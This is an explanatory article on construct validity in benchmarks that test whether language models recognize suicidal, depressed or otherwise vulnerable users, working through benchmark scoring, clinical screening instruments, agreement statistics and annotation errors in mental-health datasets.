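# Construct validity in tests of whether language models recognize vulnerable users

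## What it means to recognize a vulnerable user, and what construct validity asks

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the attribute the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits that cannot be observed directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. It now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and addiction, and researchers have begun to publish benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) that rate how well models recognize when users are vulnerable.

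*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), one such benchmark from the company Scale AI, reports that models are "substantially better at recognizing crises than at acting on them". Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of its 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has a checklist of roughly ten criteria for a good reply. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians then reworded and extended them. Three other language models vote on whether each reply meets each criterion. Some criteria concern identification, which means recognizing the user's distress and what kind it is. With criteria weighted by importance, the median score across 25 models was 82.5% for identification, 70.3% for pointing to help and 46.0% for calming the situation. Nix (2026) reported the same finding in TIME, in *AI Chatbots Often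 Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, writing that chatbots are "good at spotting distress".

Clinicians invented the users in the 718 conversations behind the 82.5% figure, so nobody in them was actually suicidal. The tested models wrote replies, which other models judged, but did not say which users they thought were in danger. Treating the figure as the rate at which chatbots notice people at risk therefore assumes that the invented users resemble real ones, that a model's reply shows whether it recognized the risk, and that the other models judged the replies correctly.

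### Disorder, symptoms, risk, situation and disclosure

A vulnerable user is a person whose condition or circumstances make harm from a conversation more likely. Benchmarks for recognizing such users use various terms (crisis detection, distress identification, depression detection) that refer to different things.

Having a diagnosed disorder is different from having symptoms now. Depression has no single biological indicator, so clinicians infer it from symptoms using the rules of a diagnostic manual. Shani and Stade (2025) point out in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* that the diagnosed group is mixed, and two patients with major depressive disorder may not share one symptom. They also cite long-term studies in which people crossed above and below the diagnostic threshold from week to week. Someone with an old diagnosis may be well on the day she writes to a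 chatbot, while someone who has never seen a doctor may be badly depressed.

Imminent risk is the chance of serious harm soon, and it can't be determined from a diagnosis or a symptom count. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) accordingly asks models to sort messages into six kinds of crisis and, in a separate task, to place suicidal messages on a five-level scale. The scale is taken from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured set of questions on suicidal thoughts and behavior. Clinicians also find it harder to judge how severe a suicide risk is than to identify it. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 151 simulated conversations. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 81.7% of the time on items about identifying suicide risk, and 65.7% of the time on how severe the risk was.

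A person need not be ill to be vulnerable. A child is vulnerable, and so is an adult who lives with a violent partner. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) includes rape, domestic violence, child abuse and sexual harassment among its seven types of crisis. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, use a less clinical definition, based on money, isolation, illness and access to resources. They asked professionals in health care and finance to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and collected replies from three chatbots to ordinary questions about health and money. A language model then rated the safety of each reply twice, once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it was given. For highly vulnerable clients, the profile lowered the rating from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale. No panel of human experts checked these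 ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but ratings fell for all three chatbots and both subjects.

Disclosure is the part of a user's vulnerability that appears in the text. A vulnerable user may disclose nothing, or may confide in only one listener. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and hiding them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Disclosure may also be indirect. In DistressBench, the user states the distress openly in 553 conversations and only implies it in 165. Vowels and colleagues note that risk often emerges gradually, through talk of hopelessness, drinking or fear, and that one risk may obscure another, as when a person who describes domestic violence is also suicidal.

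A chatbot has only the user's disclosure to go on. Recognition therefore means detecting evidence in what the user discloses that they are vulnerable, as distinct from what the model then says or does. If the text contains no sign of a user's depression, a model that misses it has not misread anything, but the user is no safer. Kempermann and colleagues tested how much fuller disclosure would help. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, choosing either facts that regular chatbot users said they would mention or facts that professionals thought most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the two safety ratings. A claim about how well models protect vulnerable people therefore needs evidence about what people disclose and about how well models detect vulnerability from it.

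### What makes a score valid

Depression is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that clinicians must infer from indicators. The phrase "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, gave the idea its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They hold that construct validation is needed whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute that has no agreed operational definition.

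Their example is an imaginary test, X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, it might just as well measure academic ambition. If X also correlates with friends' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, then anxiety becomes a more plausible explanation than ambition. Psychologists call the expected correlations convergent evidence and the expected lack of correlation discriminant evidence.

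A test of a construct usually has to be checked against another measurement rather than against the truth itself. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist whose ratings of "compulsive rigidity" are used to check a drawing test. Asked why he rated an easygoing patient as rigid, he says that the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Here, they write, "the criterion is no more valid than the test". They still consider some measures better than others. People first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of touch, and later trusted it over touch because its readings were steadier and fit with other facts, such as melting points. A language model could in principle come to read depression better than the people who label its test items, but its agreement with their labels could never show this.

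Forty years later, Messick stressed in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how someone interprets a score, not of the test itself. DistressBench's 82.5% may be a fair measure of whether replies acknowledge distress in scripted conversations but a poor measure of whether chatbots notice suicidal people in ordinary use. Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong.

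Construct under-representation means that a test is too narrow. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park leaves out traffic, so passing it is weak evidence that someone can drive in a city. DistressBench has 23 categories of conversation, including grief, psychosis and eating disorders, but none for domestic violence or debt. It would be too narrow as a measure of whether models recognize vulnerable users in general, though Rein and colleagues don't claim that it measures this.

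Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. A history exam written in long, difficult sentences lowers the scores of pupils who know the history but read slowly. Stray clues in an item can also raise scores by letting people answer correctly without the skill being tested. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Reply length may be a source of such variance in DistressBench. Within a conversation, longer replies score higher (a correlation of 0.43), and the top model writes a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. A statistical correction for length drops the top model from first place to seventh. But naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan takes words, so length partly reflects what the benchmark is meant to measure, and Rein and colleagues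 warn that the correction may be too harsh.

Benchmark designers do not often check for either fault. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the convergent and discriminant checks to rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that aim at the same concept often ranked the models differently. On BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, the accuracy ranking resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A weak correlation between two benchmarks shows that their shared name is no evidence that they measure the same construct, but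 it does not show which one is at fault, or whether both measure sound but different versions of a loose concept.

### Two instruments and seven links

A test of recognition involves two measuring instruments. The first is the model, which reads a user's messages and judges, for example, that the user is suicidal. The construct it measures is the user's vulnerability. The second is the benchmark, which gives the model a score, such as 82.5%. The construct it measures is the model's ability to recognize vulnerability. Like depression, this ability can't be observed directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes any capability of a language model as a construct in the social scientist's sense. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) likewise compare medical benchmarks to psychological tests in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should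 Prioritize Construct Validity*.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, Lin (2025) separates studies that use a model as a tool to measure something else from studies of the model itself. For a tool, Lin asks mainly for accuracy against a given criterion, stable answers when the wording of the prompt changes, and well-calibrated probabilities. A claim about what the model is like needs evidence of construct validity from the outset. Benchmarks of recognition need both kinds of evidence, because they rate a model by comparing its reading of users with somebody else's. If that other reading is wrong, the error enters the model's score.

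Suppose a man has been depressed for a month (the condition). He writes online that he has stopped sleeping and sees no point in his job (the text). An annotator marks the post "moderate depression" (the label). A benchmark designer shortens the post to one message and stores it with its label as a test item. A model answers the message (the reply), and a person or another language model grades the reply against a rubric. The designer averages a thousand grades and writes that models recognize depression (the claim). Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others are sound. The man might not mention his sleep, the annotator might mistake grief for depression, the shortened message might omit the sentence that indicated depression, or the model might recognize the depression but not mention it.

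Some benchmarks, such as DistressBench, start with a clinician's idea of a person in distress. There is no actual condition for a label to misstate, but it is an open question whether real people in distress write that way. The link between how a model responds and whether it recognizes a vulnerable user is also loose. Axios reported on an evaluation in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, had graded how models respond to simulated users. The headline, *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, described better responses as better identification.

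### Accuracy and agreement among 100 users

The statistics in this field all compare a model's verdicts with a reference standard, the best available determination of each person's true condition. Suppose a model reads messages from 100 users and flags those it judges vulnerable, and the reference standard identifies 20 of the 100 as vulnerable.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
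| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of vulnerable users the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of other users it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged users who are vulnerable, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The model's accuracy of 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that flagged nobody would reach 80%.

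F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags and both kinds of error, here 32 / (32 + 8 + 4) = 0.73. The 72 users whom the model correctly did not flag do not affect the score.

AUC applies when a model gives each user a score, so the threshold for flagging can vary. It is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable user scores higher than a randomly chosen other user, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would produce. The table allows 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged", the vulnerable user scores higher in 16 × 72 = 1,152 pairs, lower in 4 × 8 = 32, and the same in the remaining 416, so the AUC is (1,152 + 208) / 1,600 = 0.85.

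Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The model and the reference standard agree on 88 of the 100 users. But a model that flagged 24 users at random would agree with the standard on about 66, because most users are not vulnerable and most go unflagged. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

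Several of these numbers depend on how common vulnerability is, so they can change even when the model's ability to recognize it does not. If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, but only 10 of the 100 users are vulnerable, the model correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 9 others. Precision falls from 67% to 47%, F1 from 0.73 to 0.59 and kappa from 0.65 to 0.53, while accuracy rises slightly to 89%.

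Kappa's dependence on how common a label is can also mislead when kappa is used to compare human raters. Three clinicians checked a sample of DistressBench replies. Pairs of them agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a reply gave a proper disclaimer (for instance, that the chatbot is not a clinician), yet kappa was only 0.27. Hardly any reply contained a disclaimer, so chance alone would have produced most of the agreement. Kappa was also low, at 0.33, for identification, the dimension on which the claim of good recognition rests, but there the clinicians disagreed more often. They agreed on 75.1% of the identification criteria, the lowest figure for any of the benchmark's seven dimensions. Replies met about three-quarters of these criteria, so chance would give roughly 62.5% agreement. Rein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their instructions, which didn't specify whether a reply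 must name the distress or may simply act on it.

The table can also show how mislabeling users leads to misrating models. Suppose the rows are now an annotator's labels, with "flagged" meaning "labeled vulnerable", and a benchmark treats those labels as the truth. A model that read all 100 users correctly would score 88% for accuracy, and only 67% for sensitivity because the 8 people wrongly labeled vulnerable would count as misses. A model that repeated the annotator's mistakes would score 100% on both while overlooking 4 of the 20 vulnerable users. The benchmark would rank the second model first, and nothing computed from its labels could reveal the mistake.

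## How well clinical instruments measure depression and suicide risk

The usual reference standard for depression is a structured clinical interview, in which an interviewer uses set questions to work through a diagnostic manual's criteria. The manual is usually the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, fifth edition (DSM-5). Its criteria for major depression require at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, and one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause distress or disrupt daily life, and must not result from a drug or another illness. Most of the nine combine more than one symptom (sleeping too little and sleeping too much count as one), so the British Psychological Society's *Depression* counts about 20 distinct symptoms.

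Diagnostic interviews differ in how much they leave to the interviewer's judgment. The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID) is semi-structured. An experienced diagnostician asks set questions, rephrases them or follows up when necessary, and judges whether each symptom is present. Other interviews are fully scripted so that people without clinical training can conduct them. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, note that researchers consider scripted interviews "potentially more reliable but possibly less valid". Two interviewers reading the same script are more likely to reach the same result, but they can't ask follow-up questions of their own, such as whether a patient's tiredness comes from having a new baby.

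The PHQ-9 is much cheaper, because patients fill it in themselves. They rate how often each of the nine DSM symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and the ratings add up to a total between 0 and 27. A total of 10 or more is the standard cutoff for a positive screen, which means that the patient should have a fuller assessment. Suppose a nurse who works night shifts gives these answers:

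| Symptom | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure in doing things | Several days | 1 |
| Feeling down, depressed or hopeless | Not at all | 0 |
| Trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much | Nearly every day | 3 |
| Tiredness | Nearly every day | 3 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | More than half the days | 2 |
| Feeling bad about oneself | Not at all | 0 |
| Trouble concentrating | More than half the days | 2 |
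| Slowness or restlessness | Not at all | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | Not at all | 0 |
| Total | | 11 |

The nurse screens positive, with "moderate" symptoms, although she has not felt down at all. A second way of scoring the PHQ-9, the diagnostic algorithm, follows the DSM more closely and requires at least five symptoms rated 2 or higher, including low mood or loss of interest. She has only four, and they include neither low mood nor loss of interest, so the algorithm classifies her as not depressed. An interviewer would also ask whether her night shifts explain the symptoms. The cutoff can also miss depression. Suppose a man has had five of the symptoms nearly every day, including low mood, but understates them on the form by answering "several days" to each. He scores 5 and screens negative, though an interviewer's follow-up questions might have revealed the depression.

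### How often clinicians agree

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier and colleagues, 2013) tested how often two clinicians reach the same diagnosis. Patients at 11 academic centers each saw two randomly assigned clinicians, who did not know of any earlier diagnosis. The clinicians interviewed in their usual way and then completed a symptom checklist. The two interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*. For major depression in adults, which four centers studied, agreement between clinicians (kappa) was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), ranging from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 in Los Angeles. Kappa was also 0.28 for major depression in children and adolescents. For post-traumatic stress disorder in adults, it was 0.67.

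The chance that a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis is p + κ(1 − p), where κ is kappa and p is the share of patients who receive the diagnosis. At the Houston center, κ was 0.25 and p was about 0.36, so the chance was about 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.52. The second clinician would have disagreed with nearly half of the first one's diagnoses of major depression.

The criteria had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording can't explain the result. An editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, called the low reliability "obviously a problem". Regier and colleagues attributed it to how much depressed patients vary and how often they also have other disorders. One clinician might diagnose a patient with depression, an anxiety disorder, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, while another attributes all the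 symptoms to post-traumatic stress disorder. Some patients may also have changed between interviews, in which case both clinicians could have been right.

Agreement is higher with the SCID. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites kappas of 0.61 to 0.81 between raters, and 0.69 for depressive disorders when patients had two interviews. Fixed questions probably account for some of the improvement, but the design of reliability studies also matters. In many trials for the previous edition of the DSM, both clinicians watched the same videotaped interview, so the patient could not give them different answers. Those trials also used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians. For a dataset labeled from medical records, the figure from ordinary interviews is more relevant, though a doctor who has known a patient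 for months may do better than a stranger in a single session.

### The PHQ-9 against interviews

Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, combined individual records from 100 studies in which people had completed both the PHQ-9 and a diagnostic interview. Of the 44,503 participants, 4,541 had major depression according to the interview. At the cutoff of 10, the PHQ-9's accuracy depended on the type of interview:

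| Reference standard | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured interview, mostly the SCID | 47 | 85% | 85% |
| Fully scripted interview | 20 | 64% | 88% |
| MINI, a brief scripted interview | 33 | 74% | 89% |

Sensitivity differed by 21 percentage points between the first two rows, although the questionnaire and cutoff were the same in all three. Negeri and colleagues explain that scripted interviews diagnose depression in many people who don't have it, which makes the PHQ-9 appear to miss cases. The three sets of studies also recruited different people, but earlier comparisons that adjusted for such differences had found the same excess of diagnoses. A language model that detects depression from text could likewise score much worse in one validation study than in another because the interviews differed, even if it assessed people the same way in both.

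An instrument with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity exaggerates how common depression is. If 10 of 100 people are depressed, it flags 8.5 of them on average, along with 13.5 of the other 90. So 22% of people screen positive, and only 39% of those are depressed. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, found an overstatement of about this size in 44 studies with 9,242 participants. On the PHQ-9, 24.6% scored 10 or more, while 12.1% had major depression according to the SCID. The exaggeration was greater where depression was rarer. Where the SCID figure was below 10%, the PHQ-9 figure was on average 3.8 times as high. Levis and colleagues compare reporting positive screens as prevalence to counting every positive mammogram as a case of breast cancer. The practice is common. In a survey they cite of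 19 studies with titles that said they reported the prevalence of depression, 89% had used only screening questionnaires.

Raising the cutoff to 14 brought the PHQ-9's estimate of depression prevalence within half a percentage point of the SCID's, on average, across all 44 studies. But in a new study the PHQ-9 estimate could plausibly fall from 14 points below the SCID estimate to 15 points above it, and the diagnostic algorithm did no better. Two methods can also produce similar totals but identify different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* reports a survey of 4,483 German adults in which the algorithm identified 2.7% as currently depressed and a scripted interview identified 3.9%. The interview confirmed only 54.5% of the algorithm's cases, and the algorithm identified only 37.9% of the interview's.

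### Scales with different symptoms

The PHQ-9 is one of many depression scales, and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (Fried, 2017) compared the content of seven common scales and found 52 different symptoms among them. Forty percent of the symptoms appeared in only one scale, and 12% appeared in all seven. The average overlap between scales was 0.36 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of symptoms two scales share by the number that appear in either. Two ten-symptom scales with five symptoms in common would score 5/15, or 0.33.

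Scales that share few symptoms may still rank people similarly, since someone who is severely depressed may have most of the symptoms on every list. Low overlap matters more for people with milder or unusual symptoms. It also matters for tests based on text, because some symptoms are easier to put into words than others. A model might do well against a scale weighted toward sadness and self-criticism, which people write about, and worse against one weighted toward appetite and sleep. Shani and Stade add that depression questionnaires may partly measure anxiety or general distress. Fried, Flake and Robinaugh argue in *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement* that the evidence for depression measures is weak enough to raise "grave concerns" about using them for diagnosis or to track treatment.

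Instead of using scales or interviews, some researchers ask people whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. Shani and Stade cite two studies in which the answers agreed only modestly with semi-structured interviews. People may misremember, or the original diagnosis may have been wrong, since clinicians often disagree. When the interview covers only the present, someone who has recovered can also truthfully report a diagnosis that the interviewer doesn't find.

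### Suicide risk as a forecast

An interviewer who diagnoses depression is judging the patient's current condition. Suicide risk concerns what the patient may do later, so no interview can confirm it at the time, and the only true reference standard is what the patient goes on to do.

The C-SSRS measures suicidal thoughts and past behavior. The interviewer asks whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have thought about killing themselves. If they have thought about killing themselves, the interviewer asks about method, intention and plan. The answers place the person at one of five levels, from a wish to be dead to a specific plan and the intention to carry it out. A separate part on behavior covers attempts, attempts that the person or somebody else stopped, and preparations.

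Kelly Posner and colleagues, who developed the C-SSRS, published its main validation study in 2011. It covered 673 people in two groups of adolescents and one group of adults in emergency departments. C-SSRS ratings agreed well with other suicide scales and with an expert board's classification of suicidal behavior. Among adolescents who had already attempted suicide, those whose worst suicidal thoughts had been more severe were more likely to make another attempt during the study. Giddens, Sheehan and Sheehan objected in 2014 that the scale does not cover the full range of suicidal thoughts and behavior. For example, someone with a detailed plan but no intention of acting on it fits none of the five levels. David Sheehan had developed a competing scale, but readers can check this objection against the definitions of the levels.

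These studies mainly support the C-SSRS as a record of what people have thought and done. Predicting later suicidal thoughts and behavior is much harder. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 longitudinal studies from 50 years of research. No broad category of risk factor predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths much better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the five decades. Depression itself is a weak predictor. *Depression and hopelessness as risk factors for suicide ideation, attempts and death* reports average odds ratios of 1.96 for suicidal thoughts, 1.63 for attempts and 1.33 for deaths. For a risk factor that is either present or absent, an odds ratio of 1.33 would mean about 13 deaths per 100,000 people with the factor for every 10 per 100,000 without it. Recognizing every depressed user would therefore do little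 to help a model predict which of them will die by suicide.

Franklin and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed tested one risk factor at a time, and suggested using machine learning to combine many. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that tried this. AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, well above chance. Specificity was 91% to 95%, but sensitivity was only 45% to 82%, and between 6% and 17% of the people flagged went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

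The predictive values are low because the outcome is rare. If an algorithm is ten times as likely to flag a person who will go on to self-harm as a person who won't, a flag raises the odds of self-harm tenfold. In a group where 2 of every 100 people will self-harm, the odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, so 17% of those flagged are true cases. In a group where only 1 in 10,000 will, 0.1% of those flagged are true cases. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend a needs assessment and aftercare for everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm.

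Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They found 167 models, but researchers had tested only 14 of them on new groups of people. Five of those 14 performed well. The typical AUC in such tests was 0.81, which is within the range that Spittal and colleagues report. The two reviews therefore disagree mainly about what to do with predictions of this quality. Those who favor the models argue that mental health services have to ration care anyway, and that clinicians now do this by subjective judgment. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using prediction tools for people who have self-harmed, and NHS England repeats the advice. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that the institute's evidence review included only two studies. But their own review excludes scales and checklists, so it does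 not support using the C-SSRS for prediction. Most of the models also use health records and similar data, which a chatbot does not have.

### What an imperfect instrument can do

A screening test can be useful even if it gets some people wrong, as long as its error rates are known and someone follows up on the results. If 100 people complete the PHQ-9 and ten of them are depressed, clinicians need to interview only the 22 or so who score 10 or more. They will find eight or nine of the depressed people and miss one or two among the 78 they don't interview.

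Prevalence estimates can also be corrected for known error rates. If sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, the share who screen positive equals 0.15 + 0.70p, where p is the true prevalence. In the 44 SCID studies, 24.6% screened positive on the PHQ-9, which gives p = (0.246 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 13.7%, close to the 12.1% that the SCID found. The correction works here because it averages over many studies. In a single study, the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity may be quite different, and Levis and colleagues consider the variation too large for a statistical correction.

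It is unclear whether screening for depression improves health. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it, but its Canadian counterpart and the UK National Screening Committee do not. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one randomized trial that compared no screening with screening by the PHQ-9 or its eight-item version. Screening did not benefit the trial's participants, who were heart patients, but only 7% of them screened positive, too few for a firm conclusion.

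### The ceiling on a text-based test

As Shani and Stade put it, reliability sets the upper limit of validity. In classical test theory, if a measure has reliability r, no other test can correlate with it above √r, as long as their errors are unrelated. Kappa can serve as the reliability of a yes-or-no diagnosis. However well a model detected depression from text, its correlation with one ordinary clinician's diagnosis could then be at most √0.28 = 0.53. For one SCID diagnosis, taking the kappa of 0.69, the limit would be √0.69 = 0.83.

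If five clinicians interviewed each patient independently, the reliability of their average verdict would be (5 × 0.28) / (1 + 4 × 0.28) = 0.66, and the ceiling on a model's correlation with that verdict would rise from 0.53 to 0.81. Few datasets have close to that many assessments per person. A model that scores above the ceiling probably shares errors with the reference standard, perhaps because its training data came from the same clinicians. Agreement with the PHQ-9 is also limited. When 10% of people are depressed, a model that identified all of them and nobody else would flag only 39% of the people who screen positive.

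A good score on TrustMH-Bench's severity task, which uses the C-SSRS levels, is evidence that a model can sort suicidal statements by severity, but it doesn't show that the model can predict who will attempt suicide. To show that, researchers would have to follow real users over time, and even then most of the people the model flagged would probably never make an attempt.

The C-SSRS also depends on what people are willing to tell an interviewer. If the woman in Chatterjee's article had hidden her suicidal thoughts from a C-SSRS interviewer, as she did from her therapist, the interview would have placed her below the lowest level. A benchmark that treated that result as correct would then have marked a model wrong for recognizing the danger in her messages.

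## Errors in the labels that annotators assign

Researchers who download thousands of anonymous posts cannot interview the people who wrote them, so they most often rely on readers' judgments instead. Suppose a researcher collects posts from a forum about depression and writes instructions that define four levels of severity. Three annotators, who cannot question the writers and may have no clinical training, read each post and choose a level. For one post, two choose "moderate" and one chooses "mild", so the researcher records "moderate" and deletes the votes. Anyone who later downloads the dataset sees only the final label for each post, and scores models by how often they reproduce these labels.

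Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018 that tried to predict mental health conditions from social media. They counted the ways in which researchers had identified people or posts as positive cases:

| Source of the positive label | Studies |
|---|---|
| Human assessment | 27 |
| Membership of a community, accounts followed or hashtags used | 25 |
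| The user's own statement, such as "I was diagnosed with..." | 17 |
| Screening questionnaire | 14 |
| Keywords | 10 |
| Labels from earlier research | 9 |
| News reports of suicides | 2 |
| Diagnostic codes in medical records | 1 |

The counts add up to more than 75 because many studies combined methods. "Human assessment" includes clinical interviews in one study and, in others, computer scientists or paid crowd workers reading posts. In 33 of the 75 studies, researchers accepted their first labels without checking them. Most of the others added a check, often by having people read the posts that a keyword search had found. Chancellor and De Choudhury found no study that discussed which method suited the condition it was trying to detect. Negative labels were often weaker still. In 23 studies, researchers drew the supposedly healthy users at random from the platform, where some people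 are bound to be depressed.

### One symptom in the PRIMATE dataset

PRIMATE is a set of 2,003 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with depression. Five crowd workers marked whether each post answered each of the nine questions on the PHQ-9, and mental health professionals helped with quality control. Agreement between annotators (kappa) rose from 0.67 to 0.85 after the professionals became involved, a level most researchers would consider good.

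Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias, in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, checked the labels for loss of interest or pleasure, one of the two core symptoms of depression. Sirts, who was also a clinical psychology intern, reread 170 posts and applied a loose label and a strict one. The loose label required only that the post mention the symptom. The strict label required clear evidence of it, such as a writer no longer enjoying videos that used to be an escape. A post whose writer had "no drive to do anything" met only the loose standard because it didn't show that the writer had lost an earlier interest.

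The paper's precision and recall figures imply that PRIMATE labeled the symptom as present in 81 of the 170 posts, and that Sirts found it mentioned in only 22 of those. The other 59 labels (73%) were false positives by this loose standard, and 74 of the 81 were false positives by the strict one. PRIMATE also missed 16 of the 38 posts in which Sirts found the symptom mentioned. Kappa between the original and new labels was 0.09 for the loose standard and 0.03 for the strict one, barely better than chance.

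Milintsevich and colleagues chose the 170 posts from a random set of 200 because a model had got at least one of the nine symptoms wrong in each. Such posts may have worse labels than most, but even if the other 30 all had correct positive labels for loss of interest, 59 of the 111 positive labels would still be false. A more serious limitation is that only one person reread the posts. Loss of interest is hard to define, and another professional might have accepted more of the original labels.

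The new labels also lowered the score of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on PRIMATE. Its F1 for this symptom was 0.58 against the original labels, but against the new ones it was 0.42 by the loose standard and 0.18 by the strict one. Its recall rose slightly, while its precision fell from 0.56 to 0.30 by the loose standard and 0.10 by the strict one. The model had learned to flag posts much as the crowd workers did, and most of the posts it flagged did not show the symptom. It still agreed with Sirts slightly better than PRIMATE's own labels did (their F1 scores were 0.37 and 0.15), perhaps because training on many examples averages out some of the annotators' careless mistakes.

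PRIMATE's kappa of 0.85 did not reveal these errors, because high agreement shows only that annotators apply the same rule, which may be wrong. According to Milintsevich and colleagues, many of the false positives were closer to "inner tension", a symptom on a different depression scale.

### Agreement among experts and crowd workers

*Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) compared experts in suicide risk with crowd workers. Both groups read posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people who have suicidal thoughts or are worried about someone else, and rated each user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators. Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat labels with an alpha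 below 0.667 as unreliable. Alpha was 0.81 for the four experts and 0.55 for the crowd workers. The two experts who received detailed instructions agreed more closely (0.84) than the two who received only short definitions (0.77).

The crowd's combined label matched the experts' for 123 of the 245 users whom both groups rated. With the experts' labels as the reference standard and "moderate" or "severe" counted as positive, the crowd's sensitivity was 88% (140 of 159 users) and its specificity was 63% (54 of 86). Most of the errors overstated the risk. Of the 115 users whom the experts rated as moderate, for example, the crowd rated 51 as severe. Shing and colleagues prefer false alarms to misses when a person will review each case. In a benchmark nobody reviews the cases, and a model scored against the crowd's labels would lose marks for rating those 51 users as the experts did.

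Some of the experts' agreement came from the rules they followed, which told them never to lower a rating. If someone wrote that they were going to kill themselves and later wrote that they had decided not to, the label stayed at severe. The label therefore reflects the most alarming thing a person wrote, which may differ from their risk at the time of the last post.

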